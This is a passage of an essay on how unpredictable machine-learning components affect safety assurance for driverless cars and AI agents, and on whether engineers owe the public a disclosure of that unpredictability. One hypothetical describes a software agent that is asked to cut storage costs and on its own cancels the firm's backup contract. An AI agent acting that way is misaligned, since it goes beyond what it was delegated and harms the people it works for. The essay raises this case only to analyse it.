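# Acknowledged Unpredictability in Machine-Learning Autonomous Systems and the Ethics of Safety Assurance

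## Learned components, unpredictability and safety assurance

A driverless taxi has to identify what is on the road before it can plan a path. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) includes a diagram of how the American company Waymo's cars do this. A neural network takes data from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar and outputs the surrounding objects, and later stages predict how those objects will move and generate the driving actions. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A training procedure sets the weights by running the function on recorded examples, measuring how far each output is from the right answer, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the result is a learned component, which is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that a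 programmer wrote.

Engineers accept this because nobody has managed to define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. The drawback is that the people who build the car cannot foresee everything it will do. It may still drive well. Tsui gives a figure of more than 170 million miles without a human driver up to the end of 2025, with 82% to 92% fewer crashes, depending on severity, than an average human driver would have had over the same distance. But in November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls on one day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes. The other followed a collision in which a car was following a police officer's directions when something hid the officer.

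Do the engineers who build and deploy such systems owe the people affected an open acknowledgement of what they cannot predict? And can that acknowledgement justify weaker safety assurance than the public would otherwise expect? The car is an autonomous system, meaning that it makes decisions and acts on them without a human controlling each one. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) puts autonomous systems at the upper end of a scale and advisory software, such as a program that recommends drug doses to a doctor, at the lower end. Both questions apply along most of that scale, but they can't be usefully answered until "unpredictable" and "assurance" are defined.

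### What assurance has to establish

Safety assurance means giving justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in its intended use. This confidence requires good grounds, which may be missing even when a car is safe. Even thorough documentation does not guarantee that a car is safe.

This work usually produces a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. ISO 26262, an international safety standard for road vehicles, requires one. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) sketches such an argument for a learned component. The argument might start from a requirement that the component locate hazardous objects to within 20 centimetres, with a limit on how often it may fail to do so. Showing that the component meets this requirement involves narrower claims,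 such as that the test data represent the roads the car will drive on, and each claim needs its own evidence.

A(i) is the assumption that an input i comes from the intended conditions, and G(i, M(i)) is the guarantee that the network's output M(i) is good enough. No realistic network satisfies G whenever A holds, so the safety case is built around a probabilistic claim instead: P(G | A) ≥ 1 − r, where r is the highest acceptable failure rate and the probability is taken over the distribution of inputs the car actually encounters. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures, whereas assurance uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about whether the safety argument itself is complete and valid.

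Assumption A includes the operational design domain, the conditions (places, speeds, weather and so on) in which a system is meant to operate. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one example in its report on an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's cars could drive themselves only on routes the company had already mapped, at up to 45 mph, off the highways, and not in heavy rain or snow. Such limits reduce what anyone has to foresee, and a company can tighten them faster than it can repair software. In 2026, Waymo found that its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads, but it had no finished fix. According to a recall notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo's interim remedy was to add weather restrictions and update the maps.

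A limit helps only if someone or something detects that the car has reached it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that on 18 May 2026 seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction because the software failed to recognise the zone or gave priority to avoiding other hazards. Even if Waymo had formally excluded construction zones from the domain, the same failure would still have let the cars enter.

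### The single case, the rate and the kind

Calling a system "unpredictable" can mean that people cannot foresee what it will do in a single case, how often it will fail, or what kinds of failure it can have. A system can be unpredictable in one of these senses and entirely predictable in another.

A fair die is a simple example of this. Nobody can predict the next throw, but all the possible results are known in advance. On average, one throw in six gives a six, and in 600 throws the number of sixes will nearly always fall between 80 and 120.

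If a vision network misses one pedestrian in 10,000, year after year, nobody can predict which pedestrian it will miss, but an engineer can plan around the rate, for instance by adding a radar that catches most of the misses. However, the rate can change with driving conditions. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 by night. If a tenth of the test data come from night driving, the measured rate is about 11 misses in 10,000. If the fleet then does 40% of its driving at night, the rate on the road is about 41 in 10,000, even though the network's weights are the same. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* makes the general point that any measured failure rate only approximates the real one, because nobody knows exactly how often each condition will occur in use.

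Two systems with the same average performance can differ in how well people can foresee individual failures. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One fails mostly on winding roads and another mostly in fog, so a passenger can use a map or a weather forecast to decide when not to travel. For two of the six, no simple pattern separates the good trips from the bad. Unpredictability is therefore different from unreliability, since a system may fail often but quite predictably. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) draws this distinction explicitly.

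Testers may not foresee every kind of failure in a software agent, a program that carries out tasks by issuing commands and using other software. Suppose a firm gives an agent access to its accounts and tells it to cut storage costs. The testers have listed possible failures, such as deleting a needed file or leaking a password. The agent writes to the firm's backup supplier and cancels the contract. Nobody had listed that failure, so nobody had counted it, guarded against it or estimated its rate.

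Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, examined 5,001 recorded sessions of coding agents. They took 1,033 low-scoring sessions as candidate failures, used a language model to identify and describe the concrete failures, and grouped the descriptions by similarity. This produced 538 categories, an average of fewer than two sessions per category. When failures are spread across so many categories, a tester who has read hundreds of them should still expect to find new kinds.

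Li and colleagues base their remedy on the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical method that biologists use for undiscovered species. If many of the species in a sample have turned up exactly once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. The estimated chance that the next observation belongs to a new category is the number of categories seen once divided by the number of observations. Li and colleagues replace this estimate with an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it, so a developer can keep testing until the bound drops below a chosen threshold. For a threshold of 10%, and with correct labels throughout, that took 3,045 sessions on average.

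So even without knowing what kinds of failure may occur, testers can put a bound on how often a new kind will appear. They cannot predict from this what the failure will be, and a misplaced file counts the same as a wiped database. The bound also holds only if the tasks in testing match those in later use, or differ from them in a known way.

Testers can know how often a system fails without knowing anything about the next case. But if they do not know what kinds of failure are possible, the measured rate becomes less reliable, because they can count only the failures they recognise. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes the job of assurance as turning decisions under uncertainty into decisions under risk.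 This is trivial for the die, but for the vision network it takes a lot of data and assumptions that happen to hold. For the agent it may be only partly possible.

### Neighbouring notions

People most often confuse unpredictability with randomness. A random process can have a perfectly predictable rate, as the die shows. A deterministic network can also be unpredictable. If its weights are frozen and its calculation has no random step, the same image will always give the same output. Its makers may still be unable to foresee what it will do tomorrow, because they do not have tomorrow's images and cannot work through all possible ones in advance. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10 to the power of 24,082 different forms. The makers can run the network on any image they have, but if the calculation finishes only as the car acts, it is too late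 to be a forecast.

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) contrasts learned models with deterministic software, which puts the difference in the wrong place. What ordinary software offers is rules that a reader can reason from. A line of code that caps the speed at 45 mph settles the matter for an unlimited number of inputs at once, and a trained network contains no such line. (Large conventional programs surprise their authors too. The difference is one of degree, though a big one.)

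Opacity, the inability to explain how an output came about, is different from unpredictability. Most people could not say how a pocket calculator finds a square root, yet they predict without hesitation that it will be right. A double pendulum is the opposite case, since its equations are short but its motion becomes impossible to forecast within seconds. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that fails to deliver a parcel, and holds that the most important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, rather than whether anyone can explain it afterwards. Opacity does make forecasting harder, because engineers who cannot follow a system's reasoning have to rely on samples of its behaviour.

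Unpredictability concerns what a system will do, so a system can be predictable even when its specification leaves open what it should do. A car that always waits behind a broken-down van because it never crosses a solid line is predictable, but its designers may never have decided whether it should wait there.

A network can be unpredictable at all three levels even if its weights are frozen. Learning after release adds another problem, because evidence gathered before the weights changed may no longer hold.

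The last problem is lack of robustness, where a small change in the input produces a large change in the output. In an example from Burton and colleagues, a network rates an object in one video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it rates the object as 26% likely to be a human being and 67% likely to be a road sign.

Networks of this type compute a score for each label and convert the scores to percentages. With the usual conversion, the fall from 83% to 26% means that the pedestrian score dropped by about 2.6 relative to the alternatives. In the simplest case, the score is a sum of contributions from every pixel, so in an image with a million pixels, lowering each contribution by less than three millionths would produce that drop. Real networks are more complicated than a sum, and ordinary changes between frames do not all move the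 score in the same direction, but the networks are still sensitive to small changes. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point to attacks that fool a network by altering a single pixel.

The Tempe crash shows how unstable labels can impair the later stages of a driving system. According to the NTSB, Uber's system detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, alternated between the two, and then classified her as a bicycle for a while. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier positions, and without that record it mostly predicted that she would stay still. It placed her fully in the car's path 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers, worried about false alarms, had built in a one-second pause before emergency braking, which used up most of the remaining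 time. The human operator was looking down for most of those last seconds.

No one could have predicted the exact sequence of labels that night. But the designers chose the rule that discarded the history, and anyone who considered how it would handle an unstable label could have worked out what would happen. A system with an unpredictable part can therefore still fail in a way its makers could have foreseen.

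### Chance and ignorance

An older distinction, between uncertainty from chance (aleatoric) and uncertainty from ignorance (epistemic), cuts across the three levels. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the usual account, in which more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Uncertainty about the next throw of a die is aleatoric, while uncertainty about what a network will output for a type of vehicle missing from its training data is epistemic, and collecting photographs of the vehicle could reduce it.

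The distinction between chance and ignorance matters ethically because "we cannot predict this" sounds like a claim about chance, when the reason may be that nobody collected the relevant data. But the distinction depends on what the model measures. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) describes two classes of data that overlap when a model has one measured feature and separate when it has two. Adding the second feature reduces the apparent chance but increases ignorance, because the larger space has more regions with no data. A child stepping out from behind a parked van is a chance event for a car with a single roof camera, but perhaps not for one that also receives images from a camera on a lamp post.

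Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are not enough to describe uncertainty, and that researchers have used each for several different quantities. They propose starting from the decision someone has to make. Uncertainty is then the expected loss even after choosing the best available action, and its reducible part is how much further data would lower that loss.

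In the pedestrian example, suppose that failing to brake for a pedestrian counts as a loss of 1,000 and braking for a road sign as a loss of 1. At 83%, the expected loss is 0.17 from braking and 830 from driving on. At 26%, the figures are 0.74 and 260. Braking is right both times, so the swing in the percentages makes no difference to what the car should do. Uber's one-second pause reflects a much greater weight on false alarms, and with such a weight the swing can determine whether the car should brake. The calculation also assumes that the percentages are accurate probabilities. A network's 83% is a score on a scale from 0 to 100, and it may not correspond to being right 83 times in 100.

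Some critics also reject the link between ignorance and reducibility. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) cites work that treats the source of an uncertainty separately from the possibility of reducing it. This seems right for present purposes. Our uncertainty about how pedestrians will behave around driverless cars in ten years comes from ignorance, but no data we can collect today will remove it. It is more useful to ask whether somebody could reduce the uncertainty with the means at hand. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* applies a similar test to liability, based on whether any available diligent method could have predicted the harm, whether or not the designers did.

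### Three root causes

Burton and colleagues trace the difficulty to three causes: the environment, the system, and the transfer of decisions to it. They call a city street an open context because nobody can describe it fully at design time and it keeps changing afterwards, partly because people adapt to the driverless cars in it. The system is itself complicated, with several types of sensor, learned functions, and an incomplete representation of the scene. A car with no driver to fall back on also needs a response to every situation, including those in which a human would have used judgement or bent a traffic rule.

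Of these causes, the environment mainly affects the rate and the kind, because it shifts the mix of conditions and produces new ones. Rueß and Burton observe that this part of the problem comes from the task, whatever technique the engineers choose. The complexity of the system most directly affects the single case.

Transferring decisions to software removes the person who would have caught an unexpected output, and it gives the software tasks for which no agreed rule exists. Unlike the other two causes, it does not in itself make the output harder to predict. The transfer can also happen without anyone deciding on it. Burton and colleagues discuss AI Clinician, a program that recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor has the final say, but a busy doctor may stop questioning the recommendations. Burton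 and colleagues argue that the same three causes also create a responsibility gap, in which a system causes harm and no human meets the usual conditions for blame.

### From writing rules to demonstrating behaviour

Safety certification has traditionally required a correct and complete specification before a system goes into operation. Such a specification is feasible for a braking circuit but not for driving through a city. Burton and colleagues use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what the designers intend, much of it unspoken, and what they have explicitly specified.

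Machine learning lets engineers who cannot define a pedestrian supply many labelled pictures of pedestrians instead. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* points out that these pictures are still a specification, though an implicit one. The specification is also very loose, because countless functions agree with the labels on every training picture but disagree with one another elsewhere, and training selects one of them. Someone must then show that this function behaves as intended on streets that no picture covers. It does not when it reclassifies the pedestrian as a road sign between two frames. Burton and colleagues call this a "no free lunch" effect, in which the problem of writing the specification becomes the problem of demonstrating that the learned behaviour meets the intention.

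Safety is harder to assure in a neural network than in hand-written rules because a reviewer cannot trace a requirement, such as detecting pedestrians, to the lines of code that implement it and then to the test that exercises them. The evidence consists of samples of the network's behaviour, and any claim beyond those samples is an inference. Often engineers cannot measure the property they want to guarantee, so they measure a stand-in, such as stability under sensor noise, and must then argue that it is a good one.

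Testing AI Clinician directly would mean following its advice and seeing how patients do, which might harm them. Its developers instead used records of doctors' decisions to estimate how the advice would have performed. They had to assume that each decision depended only on the patient's current recorded state, and not on medical history or anything the doctor noticed at the bedside. If doctors did use such information, the estimate may be wrong.

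Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) states the company's aim in its title, and Waymo's trouble with school buses shows how hard that aim is to meet. Waymo clearly intended its cars to remain stopped while a school bus had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. It also wanted them not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles, and built a feature for that purpose. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release of 20 August 2025 changed the method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, some cars yielded to a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the release. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and the company had updated every affected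 car by 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

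## Whether engineers owe an open acknowledgement

For *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues interviewed six developers at five companies in Finland: a large software firm, two small firms serving healthcare and the process industry, a multinational consultancy and a multinational in the vehicle business. The study predates today's software agents, but it still matters because one of its conclusions combines three claims about unpredictability that people continue to treat as one.

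The interviewers largely avoided discussing ethics directly, because people define it differently. They asked mainly practical questions, such as whether the firm could trace a design decision to the person who made it. For each topic, they noted what worried the developer and what the developer had done about it. They treated a worry without an action as a lack of commitment.

All six practitioners worried about unpredictability. The vehicle developer validated the models and kept backup systems. The consultant used the system only in confined spaces. The healthcare developer had removed some functions and narrowed the role of machine learning, and said the team had so far explained every faulty result. The technology chief at the process-industry firm acknowledged a small chance of odd behaviour, pointed out that statistical tools make mistakes too, and traced errors to their causes. At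 the software firm, one data scientist decided in advance which errors were acceptable, while a colleague relied on representative training data. Both said they would react and apologise if a mistake reached customers, which Vakkuri and colleagues considered a very ad hoc plan.

They concluded from these answers that developers regard some unpredictability as inevitable with machine learning and "need to explicitly acknowledge and accept heightened odds of unpredictability".

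### Inevitable, admitted, accepted

The interviewees believed that some unpredictability is inevitable, and in any single case this is hard to dispute. But the amount is partly a design choice, as the healthcare developer showed by cutting functions. At least in 2019, using machine learning at all was also partly a choice. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) presents a 2019 survey of practitioners in which machine learning accounted for only 12% of the autonomous functionality studied, while rule-based algorithms, planners and statistical methods dominated. Many of these systems were safety-critical, with 45% of respondents rating the criticality of their systems as catastrophic or hazardous. The makers of a driverless taxi in 2026 have less choice, because nobody has written rules that recognise a pedestrian.

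The claim that developers should admit unpredictability is harder to find in the interviews. The developers mostly described awareness inside the team, whereas acknowledgement here means a statement to someone the unpredictability affects. The consultant came closest to considering one. The consultant wondered how the firm could make it clear to users that the information was uncertain, then added, "I haven't really spoken to our endusers".

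Three of the six mentioned accepting the odds of unpredictable behaviour. The study describes those odds as "minimal" in its lists of what they did, but as "heightened" in its conclusion. Both descriptions can be true, since a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses is rare and may still be ten times as common as in the software it replaced. But accepting a small risk does not imply accepting an increase in risk.

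The conclusion also moves from what developers think to what they need to do. On one reading, "need" is practical: anyone who chooses machine learning will have to live with some surprises, much as anyone who goes sailing will have to live with the weather. This is probably true and commits nobody to anything. On a moral reading, developers ought to acknowledge and accept the surprises, and then the argument requires a premise about what they owe to other people. Six interviews can't supply one, however candid they are. (Vakkuri and colleagues caution that their sample may not represent the industry, but a sample of 6,000 would have the same problem.)

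Inevitability alone also does not support acceptance. Avalanches are inevitable, but a ski resort can still close the slope. Whether anyone should accept a system's unpredictability depends on what else protects the people around it. That is a separate question from whether its makers should admit the unpredictability.

### Grounds for a duty

A developer who says nothing about a system's limits is not lying, but the silence can mislead people if something else has created an expectation. An essay on the website AIhub argues that an organisation marketing a system as autonomous implicitly promises that the system is reliable enough to run without sustained human oversight. A company that knows this promise is doubtful ought to correct it. This argument from honesty works well against advertising, but it is weaker for a pedestrian who has never heard of the company and has not relied on any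 promise.

People who supervise a system have a more practical claim, because they need to know when to step in. Uber's test car waited one second before emergency braking. An operator who doesn't know about this delay may lose that second waiting for the software to brake. Software agents create similar problems in offices. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists failures that become worse as agents gain autonomy: users can't tell what the agent is doing or plans to do next, the agent goes beyond what they thought they had delegated, and it may hand back control only after it has acted. A warning can help with the first two. But if control comes back too late, the user can only decide whether to start the agent at all, so an acknowledgement has to come before the task starts.

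Some of the people at risk neither bought the system nor operate it. Vakkuri and colleagues observe that people are often the object of an AI system rather than its users, and that autonomous vehicles share public space with unassuming passers-by. The argument from respect is that whoever exposes others to a danger, and knows something about it that they don't, should let them know. They can then keep their distance, complain, or press for regulation. (Whether they could also be said to consent is a further question.)

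Pedestrians have a lifetime's experience of how human drivers fail, and they watch for drivers who are on the phone or running late. They have no such experience of a car that can mistake a person for a road sign between two video frames. This difference may answer the objection that people impose small risks on one another all the time, as drivers do on pedestrians, without announcing them. If it does, the duty to acknowledge unpredictable failures should weaken as the public gets used to them.

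One reason to put the acknowledgement in writing is accountability. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, argues that effective safety governance requires people to be able to analyse and understand these systems' failures rigorously. A dated list of what the developers could not predict would help an investigator, who could ask why the company released the system without protection against a listed problem, or why nobody had thought of an unlisted one. But a firm might protect itself against any charge of concealment by listing thousands of vague entries, which would tell the investigator very little.

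### Professional codes

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, revised its code of ethics in 2018. According to the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM, one aim was to address algorithms that emerge from machine learning rather than directly from a designer. Under principle 1.3 of the revised code (ACM, 2018), a computing professional should fully disclose a system's relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems "to the appropriate parties".

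Principle 2.5 of the ACM code calls for extraordinary care in identifying and mitigating the risks of machine-learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the professional must reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". The code therefore requires more than acknowledging and accepting unpredictability.

The code does not define "appropriate parties". An employer or client surely counts, and so would a regulator. The case for including bystanders has to rest on broader provisions, such as principles 3.1 and 2.7. Principle 3.1 includes people affected indirectly among those who should be the central concern, and principle 2.7 encourages professionals to share information about systems' limitations and vulnerabilities with the public "as appropriate". Principle 1.2 adds an obligation to report signs of risk, if necessary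 by blowing the whistle, but warns that careless reports can also do harm.

Members of the IEEE, the professional body for electrical and electronics engineers, also undertake in their code to disclose promptly any factors that might endanger the public or the environment. This commitment covers fewer limitations than the ACM's because it excludes those that endanger nobody, but it doesn't depend on deciding who is an appropriate party to tell. Vakkuri and colleagues report that the IEEE's guidance, *Ethically Aligned Design*, encourages developers to give users technical details of their systems.

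*What is "Ethical AI"?* argues that AI arises from both computing and statistics, so its developers should follow the ethical standards of both fields. Statisticians are expected to state the uncertainty around an estimate, so on this view a company that advertised a single failure rate with no range would fall short of those standards.

These codes may do little to change how engineers work. Vakkuri and colleagues cite a 2018 study by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, which found that the ACM code had done little to alter developers' practice. All six people Vakkuri and colleagues interviewed themselves said their development practices did not take ethics into account. A code can still support the claim that a duty exists, because it shows what a profession has agreed to after long discussion, but it is poor evidence that anyone carries the duty out.

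### EU law in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this duty law. Article 13 requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to give the organisations that use them instructions covering a system's accuracy, its limitations and the known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights.

That obligation does not yet apply. The National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. The law firm VdA gives the date as 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products or serving as their safety components. Another firm, Cobalt, attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, assessment-body procedures and European Commission guidelines.

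Some duties to inform apply in December 2026. Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many software agents, must document the models' capabilities and limitations for firms that build on them. According to VdA, postponed rules on marking AI-generated content have also applied since 2 December. People can learn from these marks that a machine produced the content, but not how the machine might fail.

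Driverless cars and civil aircraft would be largely outside Article 13 even without the delay. The Act leaves them mainly to existing EU vehicle and aviation laws, and future rules under those laws need only take the Act's requirements into account.

Article 13's reference to "known or foreseeable" circumstances also limits what it can achieve. The phrase covers a camera that performs badly in fog, but not obviously the agent that cancels a backup contract, a failure nobody had thought of. A provider could describe every foreseeable danger and comply with the law without mentioning that its testers were still finding new kinds of failure in the last week before release.

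### What an adequate acknowledgement contains

"This system may behave unexpectedly" is true of almost everything with a processor in it. Compare an invented notice for the vision network that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 by day and one in 100 by night:

> In our tests the detector missed about 1 pedestrian in 100 after dark. We tested on lit streets only and have no figure for unlit ones. Until we have that figure, the cars will not use unlit roads at night.

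In the notice, the company names a hazard and the conditions in which it arises, gives a rate and shows where it came from, and states what it does not know and what it has done about that. An investigator could prove the notice wrong by finding that the cars did use unlit roads, or that the true rate was one in 50. The blanket disclaimer is useless for holding anyone to account because no investigator could ever prove it wrong.

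A good acknowledgement also makes clear whether the company could have known more. Readers will interpret "We cannot predict how the car will respond to a horse-drawn carriage" very differently if they know that the company never collected any pictures of carriages.

Engineers can produce such statements when asked. *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an exercise with practitioners from four industrial robotics projects. The researchers had language models propose specific uncertainties based on each robot's documented requirements, then met one senior and one junior practitioner from each project to find out which proposals they agreed with. Such an exercise produces a list that a team can test item by item, which is much more useful than the general worry that Vakkuri and colleagues recorded.

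Unforeseen kinds of failure are difficult to acknowledge specifically, because nobody can name a hazard that nobody has imagined. The developer can still report how many sessions the testers examined, how many kinds of failure they found, and what bound they can put on the chance of a new kind. It can also describe the limits on the damage. For example, an agent that can read the accounts but not send email cannot cancel contracts by email. The acknowledgement can therefore specify the system's permissions, and who will be told when a new kind of failure appears, instead of the hazard itself.

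One statement cannot serve everybody, because people need the information for different decisions.

| Recipient | Decision | What the acknowledgement should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Whether to approve release | Test data, untested conditions, assumptions behind the failure rate, unexplained failures |
| Operator | When to intervene | Conditions in which the system fails, signs of trouble, time left to act |
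| Passenger | Whether to ride | Risk compared with other ways of travelling, conditions in which the service stops |
| Bystander | How to behave nearby, whether to object | A visible sign that no one is driving, a public record of known failures, somewhere to complain |

The assessor should receive nearly everything, including details that would only confuse a passenger. Bystanders are the hardest to reach, because a company can't brief everyone who might cross the road, and most of them wouldn't want a briefing. In practice, a public authority has to receive the information on their behalf and be able to act on it. Much of an acknowledgement's value to passengers and bystanders therefore depends on whether the assessor is independent of the company.

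### Whether warnings change what people do

Experiments give little support to blanket disclaimers. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers on AI answers with 52 people, most of them young, highly educated and comfortable with technology, and found the disclaimers ineffective even with this group. The sample is small, and because participants rated their own trust on a five-point scale, the study can't show whether they ignored the disclaimers or never noticed them.

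A warning can also make people more sceptical of AI without protecting them from its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers warned people in advance about AI as a source of information. The warning reduced their general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of the specific false statements that an AI then gave them.

One reason may be that a general warning repeats what people already know. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) asked members of the public what could go wrong in various uses of generative AI. Most mentioned poor or false output, but few mentioned problems that begin earlier, such as in how a company collects its data or decides to release a model. The warning "AI can make mistakes" therefore covers only the failure that most people would have named unprompted.

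An older experiment suggests that making a warning specific is not enough to make it work. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's doctoral dissertation, describes a test in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population and could win prizes for accuracy. Each student first saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. Some read that the suggestion came from a person who wanted them to answer too high, some that the person wanted them to answer too low, and some that the number was random. The rest got a vague warning, modelled on the ones companies use, that its source might have been trying to influence them "one way or another". The students' answers shifted strongly in the direction of the suggestions, and none of the warnings had a significant effect.

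Even the students who received specific warnings learned from them only which way to correct, not by how much. The important thing may be that a warning gives the operator something to do, as "The detector is unreliable on unlit roads, so take over when the street lights end" does. Nobody seems to have settled this for AI systems. *The Transparency Trap* calls for experiments comparing fixed disclaimers with warnings about particular claims. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) examined the effect of telling lay users about a model's limitations, but describes itself as only a first step towards learning whether this brings their trust into line with the model's trustworthiness.

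### What disclosure does to the person who discloses

An acknowledgement might also make the person who gives it behave worse. The best-known evidence comes from Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. They made each of 147 students an estimator or an adviser. Estimators guessed the value of the coins in six jars after seeing each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine the jars closely, and wrote down a suggested value for the estimator to read.

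Estimators in all three groups earned more for accurate guesses. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately. In the other two, advisers earned more when the estimator guessed too high, which gave the advisers a reason to exaggerate. Estimators in only one of those two groups received a note, in large bold type, explaining how the adviser earned money. The jars held $18.16 on average.

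| | Shared interest | Conflict, hidden | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more on average than those who didn't, but the advice had risen by $4.00, so their guesses were further from the truth. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected estimators to discount the advice. Advisers may also have felt morally licensed to exaggerate because the estimators had been warned.

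Even honest advisers in this study tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the true value by accident. Cain's dissertation reports a second study, with 261 people and real house prices, that removed most of this problem. The four houses had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Advisers with a hidden conflict of interest suggested $236,137 on average, and those who had to disclose it in their own handwriting suggested $255,394.

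Disclosure has had better results in other experiments. Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure can increase or decrease bias, depending on whether advisers see the setting as one in which the client comes first. In an interview with Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Sah said that practising physicians and financial advisers gave better advice when they had to disclose, whereas research participants playing the role of adviser often gave worse advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are less hopeful, arguing that the experiments in which disclosure helped often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying.

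Disclosure requirements may do most good by discouraging people from creating problems they would have to disclose. Medical Xpress (2014) describes an experiment in which advisers could choose whether to take on a conflict of interest. When the conflict would not be disclosed, 63% accepted it, compared with 33% when it would be. Similarly, an engineering team that must publish the conditions it has not tested might decide to test them.

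All of these experiments concern people with a financial reason to mislead. Engineers who admit that a network is unpredictable usually have no such reason, so the strategic explanation fits them poorly. Moral licensing fits them better, because a team that has warned its users may feel that the users are responsible for the rest. Vakkuri and colleagues found something like this attitude among their interviewees, who had taken steps to prevent harm but placed the main responsibility on the user. The interviews can't show that warning users caused this attitude. If Sah is right, much will depend on whether the engineers' working culture puts safety first, and on who reads the acknowledgement. An assessor who can refuse approval gives the team a reason to keep working on the problem, but a customer who clicks "I agree" does not.

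### Objections to the duty

Several of the Finnish developers thought users didn't need information about a system's inner workings. One said that the workers in a paper plant don't really know what happens inside it and don't need to. That may well be right about network architecture. But the developers also expected users to judge the system's suggestions critically, and Vakkuri and colleagues point out that the two views are hard to reconcile. A plant worker can learn that the system makes bad suggestions when a sensor is dirty, even without knowing how many layers the network has.

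People who don't receive such information tend to invent their own rules. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) observed people using AI agents for the first time. Many were unsure what the agents could do, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. Some typed only the first step of a task, expecting to add the others later, and the agent treated that step as the whole task. Others wrote very long instructions to keep the agent from going astray. Inexperience probably explains part of this, but a plain account of the agents' limits would have answered several questions that these people had to guess at.

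The objection succeeds where the recipient can't act on the information. Telling a passenger that the car may misjudge a police officer's hand signals is of little use once the car is moving. This is a reason to tell her before she books, and to tell the assessor first.

Another worry is that acknowledging uncertainty will alarm people or destroy their trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 participants in total, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, while others also saw a range, or a sentence saying that there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Average trust in the figure was 4.52 with no uncertainty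 mentioned, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the sentence reduced trust by a statistically significant amount. Neither version affected people's mood.

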